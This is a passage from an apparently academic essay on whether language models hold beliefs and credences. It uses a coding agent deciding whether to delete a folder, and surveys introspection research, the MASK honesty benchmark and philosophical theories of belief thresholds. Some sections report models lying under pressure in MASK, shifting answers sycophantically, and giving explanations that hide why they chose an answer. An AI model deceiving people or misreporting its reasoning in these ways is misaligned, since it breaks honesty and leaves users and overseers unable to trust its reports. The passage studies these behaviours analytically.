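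The models' written reasoning suggests a simpler method. When Robin's sentence came with no context, 70% of these texts cited a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence on that basis. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of theirs. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the texts they analysed reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. They conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

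The written reasoning is the better evidence, although Zheng and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. The mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems. Zheng and colleagues themselves consider the frightened woman's sentence acceptable, so the models that accepted it as listeners were right. People also understand many remarks they would never make themselves.

Every question in the experiment was about Robin. Even the ratings of what a speaker would say were predictions about her. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model tells a developer "The folder is unused" only when it believes so. People can follow the belief norm without having heard of Moore, or write well about him while habitually lying. The experiment does undermine the argument that because models handle these sentences so well, they must grasp what assertion commits a speaker to.

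### The case for relying on answers

An observer can ask a model about almost anything, but can infer from its choices only the beliefs that affect them. Those choices also depend on the model's desires, as the refusal to delete the folder did. When a question is plain and nothing depends on the answer, the model has fewer reasons to say anything other than what it thinks, if it thinks anything. Developers also train models to answer such questions truthfully.

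Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) rely mainly on this last point in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They hold that a belief is defective if it is false. For example, it is a mistake to believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant if you aren't, but not to imagine it. In its initial training, a model learns only to predict text. If it built up a false picture of the world that predicted the text well, that picture would not be defective, so it wouldn't be a set of beliefs.

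Developers then usually train the model further. In one common method, people rate its answers and the developers adjust it to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truth, the model's internal states come to have the function of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues think these states may then be beliefs. They acknowledge that the argument is weakened by the fact that raters can only reward what they take to be true.

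They go on to define a model's credence in a proposition *p*. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways in which it might say yes, and of all the ways in which it might say no. Then

credence in *p* = *P*(assent) / (*P*(assent) + *P*(dissent))

In practice, one can approximate this using only the words "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" a probability of 0.06, its credence is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9.

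A model can assent in several words, as in "I couldn't agree more". Hofweber and colleagues count replies such as "As an AI language model I cannot address issues of this nature" as neither assent nor dissent, because they think such replies show nothing about *p*. They could have instructed the model to answer yes or no, but that would change the text it responds to.

They exclude hedged answers such as "I am quite sure that *p*" for a different reason. It is worth asking whether a speaker's hedges match their credence, and nobody could ask this if the hedges helped define the credence.

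The definition doesn't require a model's credences to be coherent. A model could have a credence of 0.9 that the folder is unused and 0.3 that it isn't, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues think a model that aims at truth ought to avoid this, and they borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. In this argument, each credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, as in the developer's penalty for confidence figures, so lower scores are better. The coherent pair 0.8 and 0.2 then scores better than 0.9 and 0.3 whether or not the folder is in use. If the folder is unused, the coherent pair scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and the incoherent pair scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. If it is in use, the scores are 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 and 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30.

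The most important limit they admit is that the ratio captures only what they call revealed belief, and it doesn't work for a model that can lie by answering contrary to what it believes. They offer no remedy because they doubt that there is a clear way to make sense of a model's beliefs apart from its text.

### Keeling and Street's doubts

Keeling and Street conclude that when researchers say a model is 90% confident, they generally mean it literally, not as shorthand. Researchers can't just be talking about which token will come next, because they attribute confidence in claims about films and geography. They also can't just mean that they have extracted a useful number, because many of them say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, which presupposes that models have some. This conclusion is about what researchers mean, and the statements could still be false.

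Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports when considering whether models have credences, or degrees of belief, at all. A system that learned to imitate human language would probably talk about being confident whether or not it had credences. They find it more promising to argue that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model that has moved around a simulated space using commands like "move left" can describe the layout afterwards, perhaps because it kept track of how likely various layouts were. But statistical patterns in language might explain this too. Researchers can also use a network's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. Keeling and Street reply that information about truth needn't take the form of a belief, let alone a degree of belief.

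Finally, they argue that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to detect them. Each report is a random draw, so a hundred reports clustered around 95% would be better evidence than one, but an observer can produce the same clustering by restricting sampling to the few most likely tokens. They also reject the yes/no ratio as a measure of credence because it ignores replies like "probably" and "unsure".

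This objection to the ratio seems right. In the worked example, 0.40 of the probability went to something other than "yes" or "no". If all of it went to refusals to discuss the matter, 0.9 might be a fair summary. If it went to "I'm not sure", the model often suspends judgement, and the ratio doesn't reflect this.

The complaint that nobody has shown how credences get into a model's answers has less force against a dispositional theorist, who counts a steady tendency to answer "yes" as part of having the belief. But this theorist still has to explain why a model that says "yes" nine times out of ten should have a credence of 0.9. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely and has to answer yes or no will probably say "yes" every time.

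### How answers can mislead

Training changes the probabilities that observers use to calculate the ratio. Hofweber and colleagues note that raters can reward an answer for being helpful, concise or elegant as well as for being truthful. Suppose raters dislike a blunt "no", and training shifts most of the probability of "no" to "I'm not sure", leaving "yes" at 0.54 and "no" at 0.01. The ratio of "yes" to "yes" plus "no" rises from 0.9 to 0.98, even though the model has learned nothing about folders.

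A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, and that it would be arbitrary to treat either as the model's real credence. Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, cite 2022 work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that models change their answers to appeal to different audiences. If a developer asks "This folder's just junk, right?", the answer may reflect the model's tendency to agree more than its view of the folder.

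A model's explanation of its answer doesn't necessarily reveal why it gave that answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first. The models began to favour the first option, but generally gave other reasons when explaining their choices.

### Whether models can report on themselves

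A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. It must also represent those states as its own instead of merely reacting to them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number gets too high has privileged access but doesn't represent anything about itself.

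The evidence for privileged access is mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than another model that had the same information. This seems to conflict with Price's view that believers have no special advantage in predicting themselves. Singh and colleagues note that the model may simply have run through each situation to see what it would do. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

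In an experiment on competing beliefs, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" competed inside the network. They sorted the cases into three groups, and the models learned from examples to predict, with some success, which group a case belonged to. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that was given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the conflicting evidence. It did at least as well as the models. On one measure it was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3-27B. The models' success therefore doesn't show that they were drawing on their own beliefs.

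Some researchers alter a model's internal state so that they know what an accurate report would be. In concept injection, they add a pattern associated with a concept to the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models can give accurate reports, though inconsistently. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four models often reported this as an injection, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. They may have detected that something was unusual but not identified what it was.

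Later studies also show that some of a model's reports depend on the states they describe, though it is much less clear that models can find out about those states in general. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify its content, and injection also makes them more inclined to answer "yes". *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that responses carried information about which concept the researchers had injected, but that no result required the model to monitor itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) located network components that influence whether a model reports an injection.

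Asking a model about its state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models' numerical ratings of their emotion-like states. Altering the state changed the rating as expected, but the question itself disturbed the state, and the rating didn't track the state as it was before the question. If the same happens with confidence, a developer who asks the agent how sure it is about the folder may get an accurate report of a confidence level that the question helped to create.

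These results matter more for some answers than for others. Singh and colleagues mention a view, which they associate with the philosopher Alex Byrne, that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. To answer "Is the folder unused?", an agent has to examine the folder, not itself, so poor introspection is no reason to distrust its "yes" as a sign of what it believes. "How confident are you?" is a harder question. The agent could estimate the odds from the evidence, but its estimate may not match the credence that guides its behaviour. Experiments that compare reports with bets and tool use can test whether the two match.

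### MASK and the neutral question

Ren and colleagues built MASK, a test of honesty, on the assumption that a model believes what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. For each claim, they ask the model a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they record no belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a motive to say something false, such as a job writing publicity for a company with something to hide. A second model judges what each reply implies about the claim. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, it counts as a lie, whether or not the neutral answers were correct.

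In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the test's 1,500 examples and Grok 2 on 63%, the lowest and highest rates among the ten prominent models that Ren and colleagues list. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public part of the test on twelve newer models and found high honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

Ren and colleagues offer some support for their assumption that answers given without pressure express a model's beliefs. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if they had firmer beliefs. And after GPT-4o answered under pressure, they asked it to step out of its role and say whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the MASK verdicts in 83.6% of cases. But these replies were also given without pressure, so they can't independently show that such answers express beliefs.

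*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a model may be playing a part when it answers. One MASK prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included descriptions of a ramrod-straight posture and adrenaline coursing through its veins. This looks like fiction, so a false statement in the reply may not be a lie by the model, just as a novelist isn't lying when a character lies.

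A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get any other answer from it, and they think its belief had actually changed. If so, comparing its new answer with its old one would wrongly suggest that it was lying.

After MASK prompts, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity again when simply asked to stop role-playing. This suggests that it had kept its usual beliefs throughout, as Ren and colleagues assume. The result casts doubt mainly on whether Gemini meant to deceive anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a more modest term, "default belief", for what a model's ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. That seems a fair description of what neutral questions measure.

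For ordinary facts, and for models with no reason to mislead, a default belief is probably a good guide to what the model takes to be true. But a model might mislead people even when the question looks neutral. If it gave the same false answer all five times, MASK would record the falsehood as its belief and score the model as honest for repeating it under pressure.

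## Belief thresholds that depend on what is at stake

Suppose the coding agent's 90% figure is an honest and accurate report of its credence that the folder is unused. Whether the agent also believes the folder is unused depends on how much credence belief requires, and on whether it requires the same amount when the folder has a backup as when it doesn't.

### The Lockean thesis

The simplest view uses the same threshold for every belief, whatever is at stake. According to the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, believing a proposition means having a credence in it above some threshold between 0.5 and 1. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, states the thesis as a claim about rationality: it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to have a credence in it above the threshold. On this view, whether the folder has a backup makes no difference to whether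 the agent believes it is unused.

Douven notes that the thesis conflicts with the very natural principle that if it is rational to believe each of two things, it is rational to believe both together. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the agent has a credence of 0.93 that one folder is unused and the same credence about another, unrelated folder. Its credence that both are unused is 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.86, which is below the threshold. So the agent believes that the first is unused and that the second is unused, but not that both are.

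Lotteries are a further problem for a belief threshold, because they can lead a rational person to hold beliefs that can't all be true. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the person's credence that any given ticket will lose should be 0.999. If the threshold is 0.99, the person believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one of the tickets will win.

Some philosophers accept this sort of inconsistency because they think careful people are routinely inconsistent in this way. *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (Weatherson 2005) discusses David Christensen's example of a historian who is confident of every claim in her book but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each, her credence that all of them are true should be about 0.05, so the preface seems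 sensible.

Weatherson replies that the historian needn't believe everything she writes. A detective asked for her best guess may give a long account of the crime without qualifying each sentence, then keep investigating other suspects, which would be odd if she already believed her account. The historian can likewise regard most of her claims as probably true. Weatherson admits that travel guide writers should believe what they write, but says they seem much less likely to write modest prefaces. An agent's list of 300 folders that are safe to delete seems closer to a travel guide than to a speculative history, so the reply may not help in that case.

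Weatherson also objects, following Robert Stalnaker, that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Credences of 0.9786 and 0.9875 do not differ in any important way, but with a threshold of 0.98, only the second would be a belief.

### A threshold set by costs and benefits

Decision theory supplies thresholds that aren't arbitrary. Suppose that acting on *p* gains *g* if *p* is true and loses *l* if it is false, while refraining is worth 0 either way. For an agent whose credence in *p* is *c*, acting has an expected utility of

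*c* · *g* − (1 − *c*) · *l*

This is positive when *c* · (*g* + *l*) is greater than *l*, so the agent should act when

*c* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

In the folder case, *g* is the value of the freed disk space and *l* is the loss from deleting a folder that somebody still needs. *l* might be 4 if there is a backup, for the nuisance of restoring the files, and 99 if there isn't. The agent's credence is 0.9 in every row below.

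| Situation | *g* | *l* | Threshold | Expected utility of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | +0.5 |
| No backup | 1 | 99 | 0.99 | −9 |
| Backup, but the disk has plenty of room | 0.3 | 4 | 0.93 | −0.13 |
| No backup, but the disk is about to fill up | 20 | 99 | 0.83 | +8.1 |

The combined view requires both high credence and willingness to act, so in the first row the agent believes that the folder is unused, but in the second it doesn't. The other two rows show that the threshold depends on the ratio of *l* to *g*, not on danger alone. Multiplying both by a thousand leaves the threshold unchanged, and an agent can stop counting as a believer simply because the disk space stops being useful.

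The formula can also give very low thresholds. Suppose that leaving a building when the alarm sounds makes people worse off by 1 if there is no fire and better off by 99 if there is. They should then leave at any credence above 0.01, but a credence that low is far too little for believing that there is a fire. A value-dependent threshold for belief therefore needs a floor, usually 0.5 or higher.

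It also needs to explain what happens when there are more than two options. Suppose the folder has a backup, but the agent can find out for certain whether anyone uses it by asking the developer, which reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. Asking first is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which beats the 0.5 from deleting at once. Deleting at once is better only if the agent's credence is above 0.975. So an agent that counted as believing the folder was unused would stop counting as believing it once the developer was available to ask. Bratman's ladder example raises the same problem, but here very little is at stake. People check things they believe whenever checking is easy enough, so on a theory that treats every such check as a sign of missing belief, few people will count as believers.

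### Belief as settled preference

Philosophers came to value-dependent thresholds partly by thinking about knowledge. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) describe two versions of a case in which Hannah has left three sandwiches in the fridge and told her friend Sarah that the one on the right is almond butter. In the first, a guest with no allergies asks for almond butter, and Sarah hands over the sandwich on the right. She seems to know what it is. In the second, the guest is a nephew with a severe peanut allergy, and one of the other sandwiches is peanut butter, which looks the same as almond butter. Sarah gives him the tuna, which she can recognize by sight. Now she seems not to know which sandwich is almond butter, although Hannah told her exactly the same thing.

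Pragmatic encroachment is the idea that practical matters can affect whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it. It is puzzling because most philosophers think that evidence alone determines how confident a person should be. Weatherson's solution is that practical matters affect how confident someone must be to count as believing something. Sarah's justified credence is the same in both versions, but when the nephew is in the kitchen, it is no longer high enough to count as belief.

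On Weatherson's 2005 account, someone believes *p* if supposing that *p* is true would not change any of their relevant preferences. With a backup, the agent prefers deleting the folder (+0.5) to leaving it (0). Supposing that the folder is unused doesn't change that preference (deleting is then worth +1), so the agent believes that the folder is unused. Without a backup, it prefers leaving the folder (0) to deleting it (−9). Supposing that the folder is unused would reverse that preference, so the agent doesn't believe that the folder is unused.

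The full account also tests preferences that depend on further suppositions, such as what the agent would prefer if the developer had left the company. It covers only options that the person really has and takes seriously, because without that limit hardly anyone would believe anything. Weatherson imagines a bet that wins eternal life in paradise if a statue waves back because of random quantum effects, and otherwise loses a penny. Anyone sensible would take the bet, but on the supposition that the statue won't wave, they would rather keep the penny. Without the limit, this change in preference would mean that they lack the belief that statues don't wave. They do believe it, and it would be silly to deny this because of a bet nobody has offered them.

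On Dorit Ganson's account, as Ross and Schroeder present it, believing *p* requires being willing to act as if *p* in all or most circumstances. But a person doesn't count as believing *p* in circumstances where their credence isn't high enough for them to act that way. An agent that would delete the folder in most ordinary situations would normally believe the folder is unused, but not while facing the choice without a backup. For Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, believing *p* requires enough credence for *p* to be one's reason for doing each of the relevant things. The agent's reason for deleting the folder could be that it's unused if there were a backup, but not otherwise.

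These accounts agree about the folder, but they have trouble with propositions that make no difference to anything. Weatherson believes that Caesar had breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon. Neither supposing that Caesar did nor supposing that he didn't would change any of Weatherson's preferences, so without an extra condition Weatherson would believe both. The 2005 account therefore adds a rule that in effect requires a credence above 0.5 for belief. Ross and Schroeder reply with the case of someone who knows that an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads, and they ask about the next penny that a Lithuanian xylophonist will toss. Nothing depends on the toss and the credence is above 0.5, so on Weatherson's account this person has to believe that the penny will land heads, when surely they could have no opinion.

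### Treating something as true

Ross and Schroeder think it is a mistake to explain belief, as all these accounts do, by whether a person's credence would justify acting as if *p*. They hold instead that believing *p* involves an automatic tendency to treat *p* as true when reasoning.

Their example is Renzo, who has to return a DVD before the shop closes. The express train costs $3. The local train costs $2 but has an even chance of not stopping at the right station, in which case he has to pay a $5 fine. Renzo works out that the local will cost $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. His calculation assumes that the scanner at the station will accept his ticket. A more anxious Renzo includes a 0.0001 chance that it won't and he'll have to pay again. His average costs are $4.5002 for the local and $3.0003 for the express, so he takes the express too. Both act as if the ticket will work,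 but only the first Renzo treats it as true.

People have to reason like the first Renzo most of the time, because nobody could allow for every remote possibility before catching a train. But it must be possible to override this tendency when a mistake would be disastrous. So Ross and Schroeder make it defeasible, meaning that something else, such as noticing a peanut allergy, can override it without removing it. On their account, Sarah can still believe that the sandwich on the right is almond butter while she reaches for the tuna.

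So neither the 90% estimate nor the refusal to delete the folder shows whether the coding agent believes the folder is unused. An agent with that belief would normally plan as though the folder were unused. If there were no backup, it might notice the danger and start weighing probabilities while still having the belief. Another agent might use the 90% probability in all its calculations and delete the folder when there was a backup, without ever believing that it was unused. An observer who saw only which folders the agents deleted couldn't tell the two apart.

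This view also better explains why a false belief is a mistake. Suppose the folder turns out to be in use, and the developer tells the agent that it was wrong. If the agent only had a credence of 0.9, it can fairly reply that it allowed for a 10% chance of this, but it can't say that if it believed the folder was unused. Ross and Schroeder argue that no view on which belief is just a high enough credence can explain why false beliefs are errors, whether or not the threshold moves. The objection is good, but a defender of thresholds could reply that someone who "more or less" believes something is also more or less wrong if it is false.

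Weatherson came to agree with much of this. In the 2024 book chapter *Belief*, Weatherson drops the rule about credences above 0.5 and instead requires that there be some possible decision in which the person would take *p* for granted. Nobody would take it for granted that a die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, so nobody has to believe it, even though it is two-thirds likely. The person must also give the same answer, for the same reasons, to any question they are currently interested in when "if *p*" is added to it. Without a backup, the agent answers "Should I delete the folder?" with "no" and "If the folder is unused, should I delete it?" with "yes", so it doesn't believe that the folder is unused. With a backup, it answers "yes" to both. But if it reached the first "yes" by weighing a 90% chance against a 10% chance, its reasons are different, and it still doesn't believe that the folder is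 unused.

### Beliefs that come and go

The main remaining disagreement is about whether a change in stakes can change a belief. Ross and Schroeder hold that a fully rational person doesn't gain or lose a belief just because their preferences change, unless that change is evidence about whether the belief is true. In their example, Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but not confident enough to bet her life on it to win a penny. If she stopped believing it when offered the bet and believed it again when the offer was withdrawn, her beliefs about building materials would depend on which bets she was offered. On their account, she keeps the belief, and the bet only overrides her tendency to take it for granted that steel is stronger. They add that dropping a belief and picking it up again would be a waste of effort.

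Weatherson answers that their alternative is stranger. Suppose Stella still believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. She also believes that if it is, taking the bet will win her a penny and cost her nothing, so if she thinks about it, she should conclude that it will. She would like a penny, yet she turns the bet down, and everyone agrees that she is right to. It is hard to see how a rational person can refuse to do something they believe would get them what they want with no downside. Weatherson would rather say that Stella has stopped believing that steel is stronger, while admitting that this isn't very intuitive either.

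Ross and Schroeder can say that the principle about taking free pennies holds only while nothing overrides the beliefs it relies on. That is consistent, but it weakens the link between belief and action that made a dispositional account attractive. Weatherson's view keeps the link but gives up the idea that beliefs stay fixed when the stakes change. The 2024 chapter makes this view's verdict about Stella easier to accept by comparing beliefs to maps. Ramsey called beliefs maps by which we steer, and Weatherson notes that the Melbourne street directory he grew up with was ideal for driving and useless for hiking. People change maps when they change activities, and they can easily change back. The chapter allows that someone can stubbornly use the same map for everything, in which case their beliefs don't vary with the stakes, though they should.

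Schroeder later argued that some forms of pragmatic encroachment can be more stable than the critics suppose, so long as belief and credence are distinct states. In that case, a small change in what someone wants doesn't automatically change their beliefs.

Purists reject this approach because they think only truth and evidence bear on whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it. On their view, the backup changes only what the agent should do. The agent has a credence of 0.9 both times, so if that counted as belief before, it still does. The usual objection to purism is that it would be bizarre for Sarah to say, "I know this is the almond one, but I'll give him the tuna to be safe." A purist can reply that it is bizarre because it would alarm the nephew, or that Sarah never knew.

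Leary explains such cases differently, arguing that the stakes do give people a reason not to believe, but the wrong kind of reason. A large bribe can be a reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese without being evidence that it is. In the same way, the allergy might give Sarah an excellent practical reason to withhold belief even though her evidence still fully justifies believing. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, start from the idea that the same evidence can allow more than one attitude. If Hannah's word makes both believing and holding back reasonable, practical considerations can favor one over the other without changing what the evidence supports.

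The purist position seems to give the simplest description of an agent whose credence and choices are both well understood. The credence of 0.9 and the stakes already explain the deletion in one case and the refusal in the other, so saying that a belief vanished in between adds little. The stakes-dependent accounts are more useful when an observer wants to know what the agent is relying on right now. Experiments can test whether models move their thresholds as penalties change. But if a model abstains more often when wrong answers are penalized more heavily, Weatherson could say that it has lost some beliefs and a purist could say that it has only become more careful, and the answers alone wouldn't show who was right.

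### Failing to believe and suspending judgement

If Friedman is right that suspending judgement is an attitude of its own, removing an agent's backup can take away its belief without making it suspend judgement. The Lockean thesis, by contrast, leaves room to describe the agent without a backup as having suspended judgement, provided its credence is too high for disbelief and too low for belief.

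Friedman tries several ways to define suspended judgment in terms of not believing, and finds counterexamples to each. Someone who is terrified of spiders may refuse to believe anything about how well spiders see, just to avoid thinking about them. This person has no belief either way and is actively resisting one, but isn't agnostic about spiders' eyesight. Adding the requirement that people hold back because their evidence is poor doesn't help. Suppose someone is agnostic about life on Mars because there is no way to find out, and then NASA announces a test that would settle it. They no longer have that reason to be agnostic, but they surely still are until they make up their mind. So something besides their lack of belief and their reasons for it must have made them agnostic.

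Friedman later suggested that suspension is in effect a questioning attitude, whose object is a question, such as whether the folder is unused, instead of a proposition. This description fits some agents better than others, even if all of them would count as abstaining. An agent that leaves the folder alone, asks the developer about it and checks when somebody last opened it is treating the question as open. But one that has a rule against deletion and moves on to the next folder may have no attitude to the question at all, like the person who avoids thinking about spiders.

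Philosophers who identify belief with a credence of 1 can identify disbelief with a credence of 0 and suspension of judgement with everything in between. On this view, someone with a credence of 0.9 suspends judgement whatever the stakes. Friedman objects that in some cases a person should have a credence of 0 in something and may still suspend judgement about it. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) defends the view by replying that this objection conflates two notions of rationality and two ways of lacking evidence. Most people would find the view too strict for everyday belief, since hardly anyone is completely certain that their keys are on the hook.

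### Stability under new information

Hannes Leitgeb has tried to defend the Lockean thesis against the lottery paradox without appealing to what anyone wants. As Staffel explains, Leitgeb wants to keep three assumptions together: a rational person's beliefs are consistent and include the conjunctions of whatever they believe, their credences obey the laws of probability, and they believe exactly what has a credence at or above some threshold. He lets the threshold depend on the person's credences, and chooses it so that what they believe would stay probable as they learned more.

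*A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* gives the definition. A proposition *X* is stable at level *r* if

*P*(*X* | *Y*) > *r*

for every *Y* that is compatible with *X* and has a probability above 0. In other words, no piece of information that leaves *X* possible would bring its probability down to *r* or below.

Suppose the folder is left over from moving to a new server (probability 0.6), left over from a test (0.3), or in use (0.1). The agent's credence that it is unused is then 0.9. Of all the evidence that leaves "unused" possible, learning that the folder didn't come from the move would lower this credence the most, to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so "unused" is stable at a level of 0.5. Now suppose instead that there are ten ways the folder might have been left over, each with a probability of 0.09. The credence that it is unused is still 0.9, but ruling out nine of the ten would lower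 it to 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47, so "unused" is no longer stable at that level.

A lottery is like the second case. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, but that would drop to 0.5 if someone learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2. So "ticket 1 will lose" isn't stable at 0.5, and a person needn't believe it even though it is very likely. This matches what people tend to say about lotteries.

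An obvious objection is that the folder's status shouldn't depend on how finely the agent divides up the explanations for it. If the world is described in enough detail, very little short of certainty will be stable. Douven and Rott report Rott's criticism that the theory is too sceptical for a similar reason, and they compare the theory with its rivals by calculating how often randomly chosen probabilities would allow a person to believe anything informative. Leitgeb can reply that the context determines which distinctions matter. That is easier to accept for a person with a definite question in mind than for a language model, which has no obvious official list of possibilities. Researchers can still measure how well the model's answers hold up when it receives new information.

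Belief can require stability and also depend on stakes. Staffel notes that Leitgeb's later papers leave open how the context sets the threshold, so costs and benefits could set it. The agent would then have a harder test to pass, because its credence would also have to stay above the threshold after new evidence. With a backup, the threshold is 0.8. A credence of 0.9 clears it, but in the three-possibility case one piece of bad news would lower that credence to 0.75, which is below the threshold.

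### Who should weigh the costs

Philosophers of science debated a version of this question in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient takes much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

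Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, but should work out how probable they are and let other people combine those probabilities with their own values. This is attractive because one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. If the agent tells two developers that the folder is unused, that may be good enough for the one with a backup, but the one without may lose a project. If it tells them both that there's a 90% chance it's unused, each can apply the threshold that suits their own situation.

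Rudner had already considered this move. He thought that a scientist who announces that a hypothesis is 90% probable has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability is 90%, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey's side can answer with Elliott's point that having a credence of 0.9 is not the same as believing something about a probability. But Rudner's objection has some force against a program that prints a figure, because somebody had to decide when the program had done enough work to print one. Isaac Levi objected on different grounds that accepting a hypothesis is distinct from acting on it, so the consequences of an action needn't affect what a scientist accepts.

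Jeffrey's division of labour suits a model that only answers questions, but it is harder to apply to an agent, which will either delete the folder or leave it. The agent can hand the decision back to the developer, but the delay can cause problems too, especially if the disk is filling up at night while the developer is asleep.

More recently, some philosophers have argued that moral stakes, as well as practical ones, can affect how much evidence a belief needs, a view they call moral encroachment. Quanbeck and Worsnip quote an example from Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder. Someone who is trying not to drink goes to a reception and proudly resists the wine, but a visiting speaker spills some on their sleeve. At home their spouse smells it and clearly thinks they have been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think that people can wrong each other just by what they believe. A supporter of moral encroachment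 would say that, although the smell is decent evidence, the spouse needed more than usual because a false belief would be hurtful.

Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, propose extending both kinds of encroachment to AI. They take a broadly dispositional view of belief, but accept the term "belief-like states" for readers who object to "belief". They focus mainly on programs that make predictions about people, such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies. Ma and Valton think the possible effects on a person's sentence and the possible discrimination should have influenced how much evidence the program needed before it produced a score. They disagree with each other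 about whether such a score would wrong Borden if nobody saw it or acted on it.

Ma and Valton's medical example shows how this might work. A program estimates a 75% chance that one patient has flu and a 75% chance that another has prostate cancer. A review of the symptoms is enough for flu, but the program should also require a blood test, a scan and a biopsy for cancer. For simplicity, Ma and Valton keep the estimate at 75% after the extra tests, which make the program more confident that 75% is about right.

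This differs from the threshold in the folder example. If an action is worth taking only above a probability of 0.99, then 0.75 isn't high enough, however much evidence supports it. Extra tests are useful because they might change the probability and the doctor can wait for them. Higher stakes don't always call for more evidence before acting. If catching a cancer early gains 20 and an unnecessary biopsy loses 1, the biopsy is worth doing at any probability of cancer above about 0.05. Doctors need less evidence to justify looking for a more dangerous disease. Ma and Valton allow for this by saying that the program's designers should consider both false alarms and missed cases.

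They also think the requirements should depend on how people will use the program. A program that decides on treatment by itself should need much stronger evidence than one that advises a doctor, and a symptom-checking website should need less than either. This partly answers Jeffrey's objection, because the designers can choose a standard for each use.

But it matters whether the stakes change the agent's credence or the standard of evidence it must meet. Ma and Valton favour raising the standard, though they don't commit to this. The folder example gives a reason to agree with them. Suppose the agent lowered its reported figure from 90% to 70% because deletions can be disastrous. A developer with a backup, who should delete at anything above 80%, would then keep a folder worth deleting. A developer without a backup, who already demands 99%, would keep the folder at either figure, so the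 lower one would make them no safer.

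## Experiments that compare stated confidence with later choices

A developer can use the agent's stated 90% to predict its behaviour only if the figure is related to what the agent does. Researchers test this by asking a model for a probability and then giving it a decision that should depend on that probability.

### Answering a question and continuing a text

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this comparison that involved no decision. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, they presented models with the same chance events both as multiple-choice questions about the odds and as unfinished texts to continue. In the paper's original version, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024), they called the chosen option the model's "stated answer" and the probabilities of the possible continuations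 its "revealed belief".

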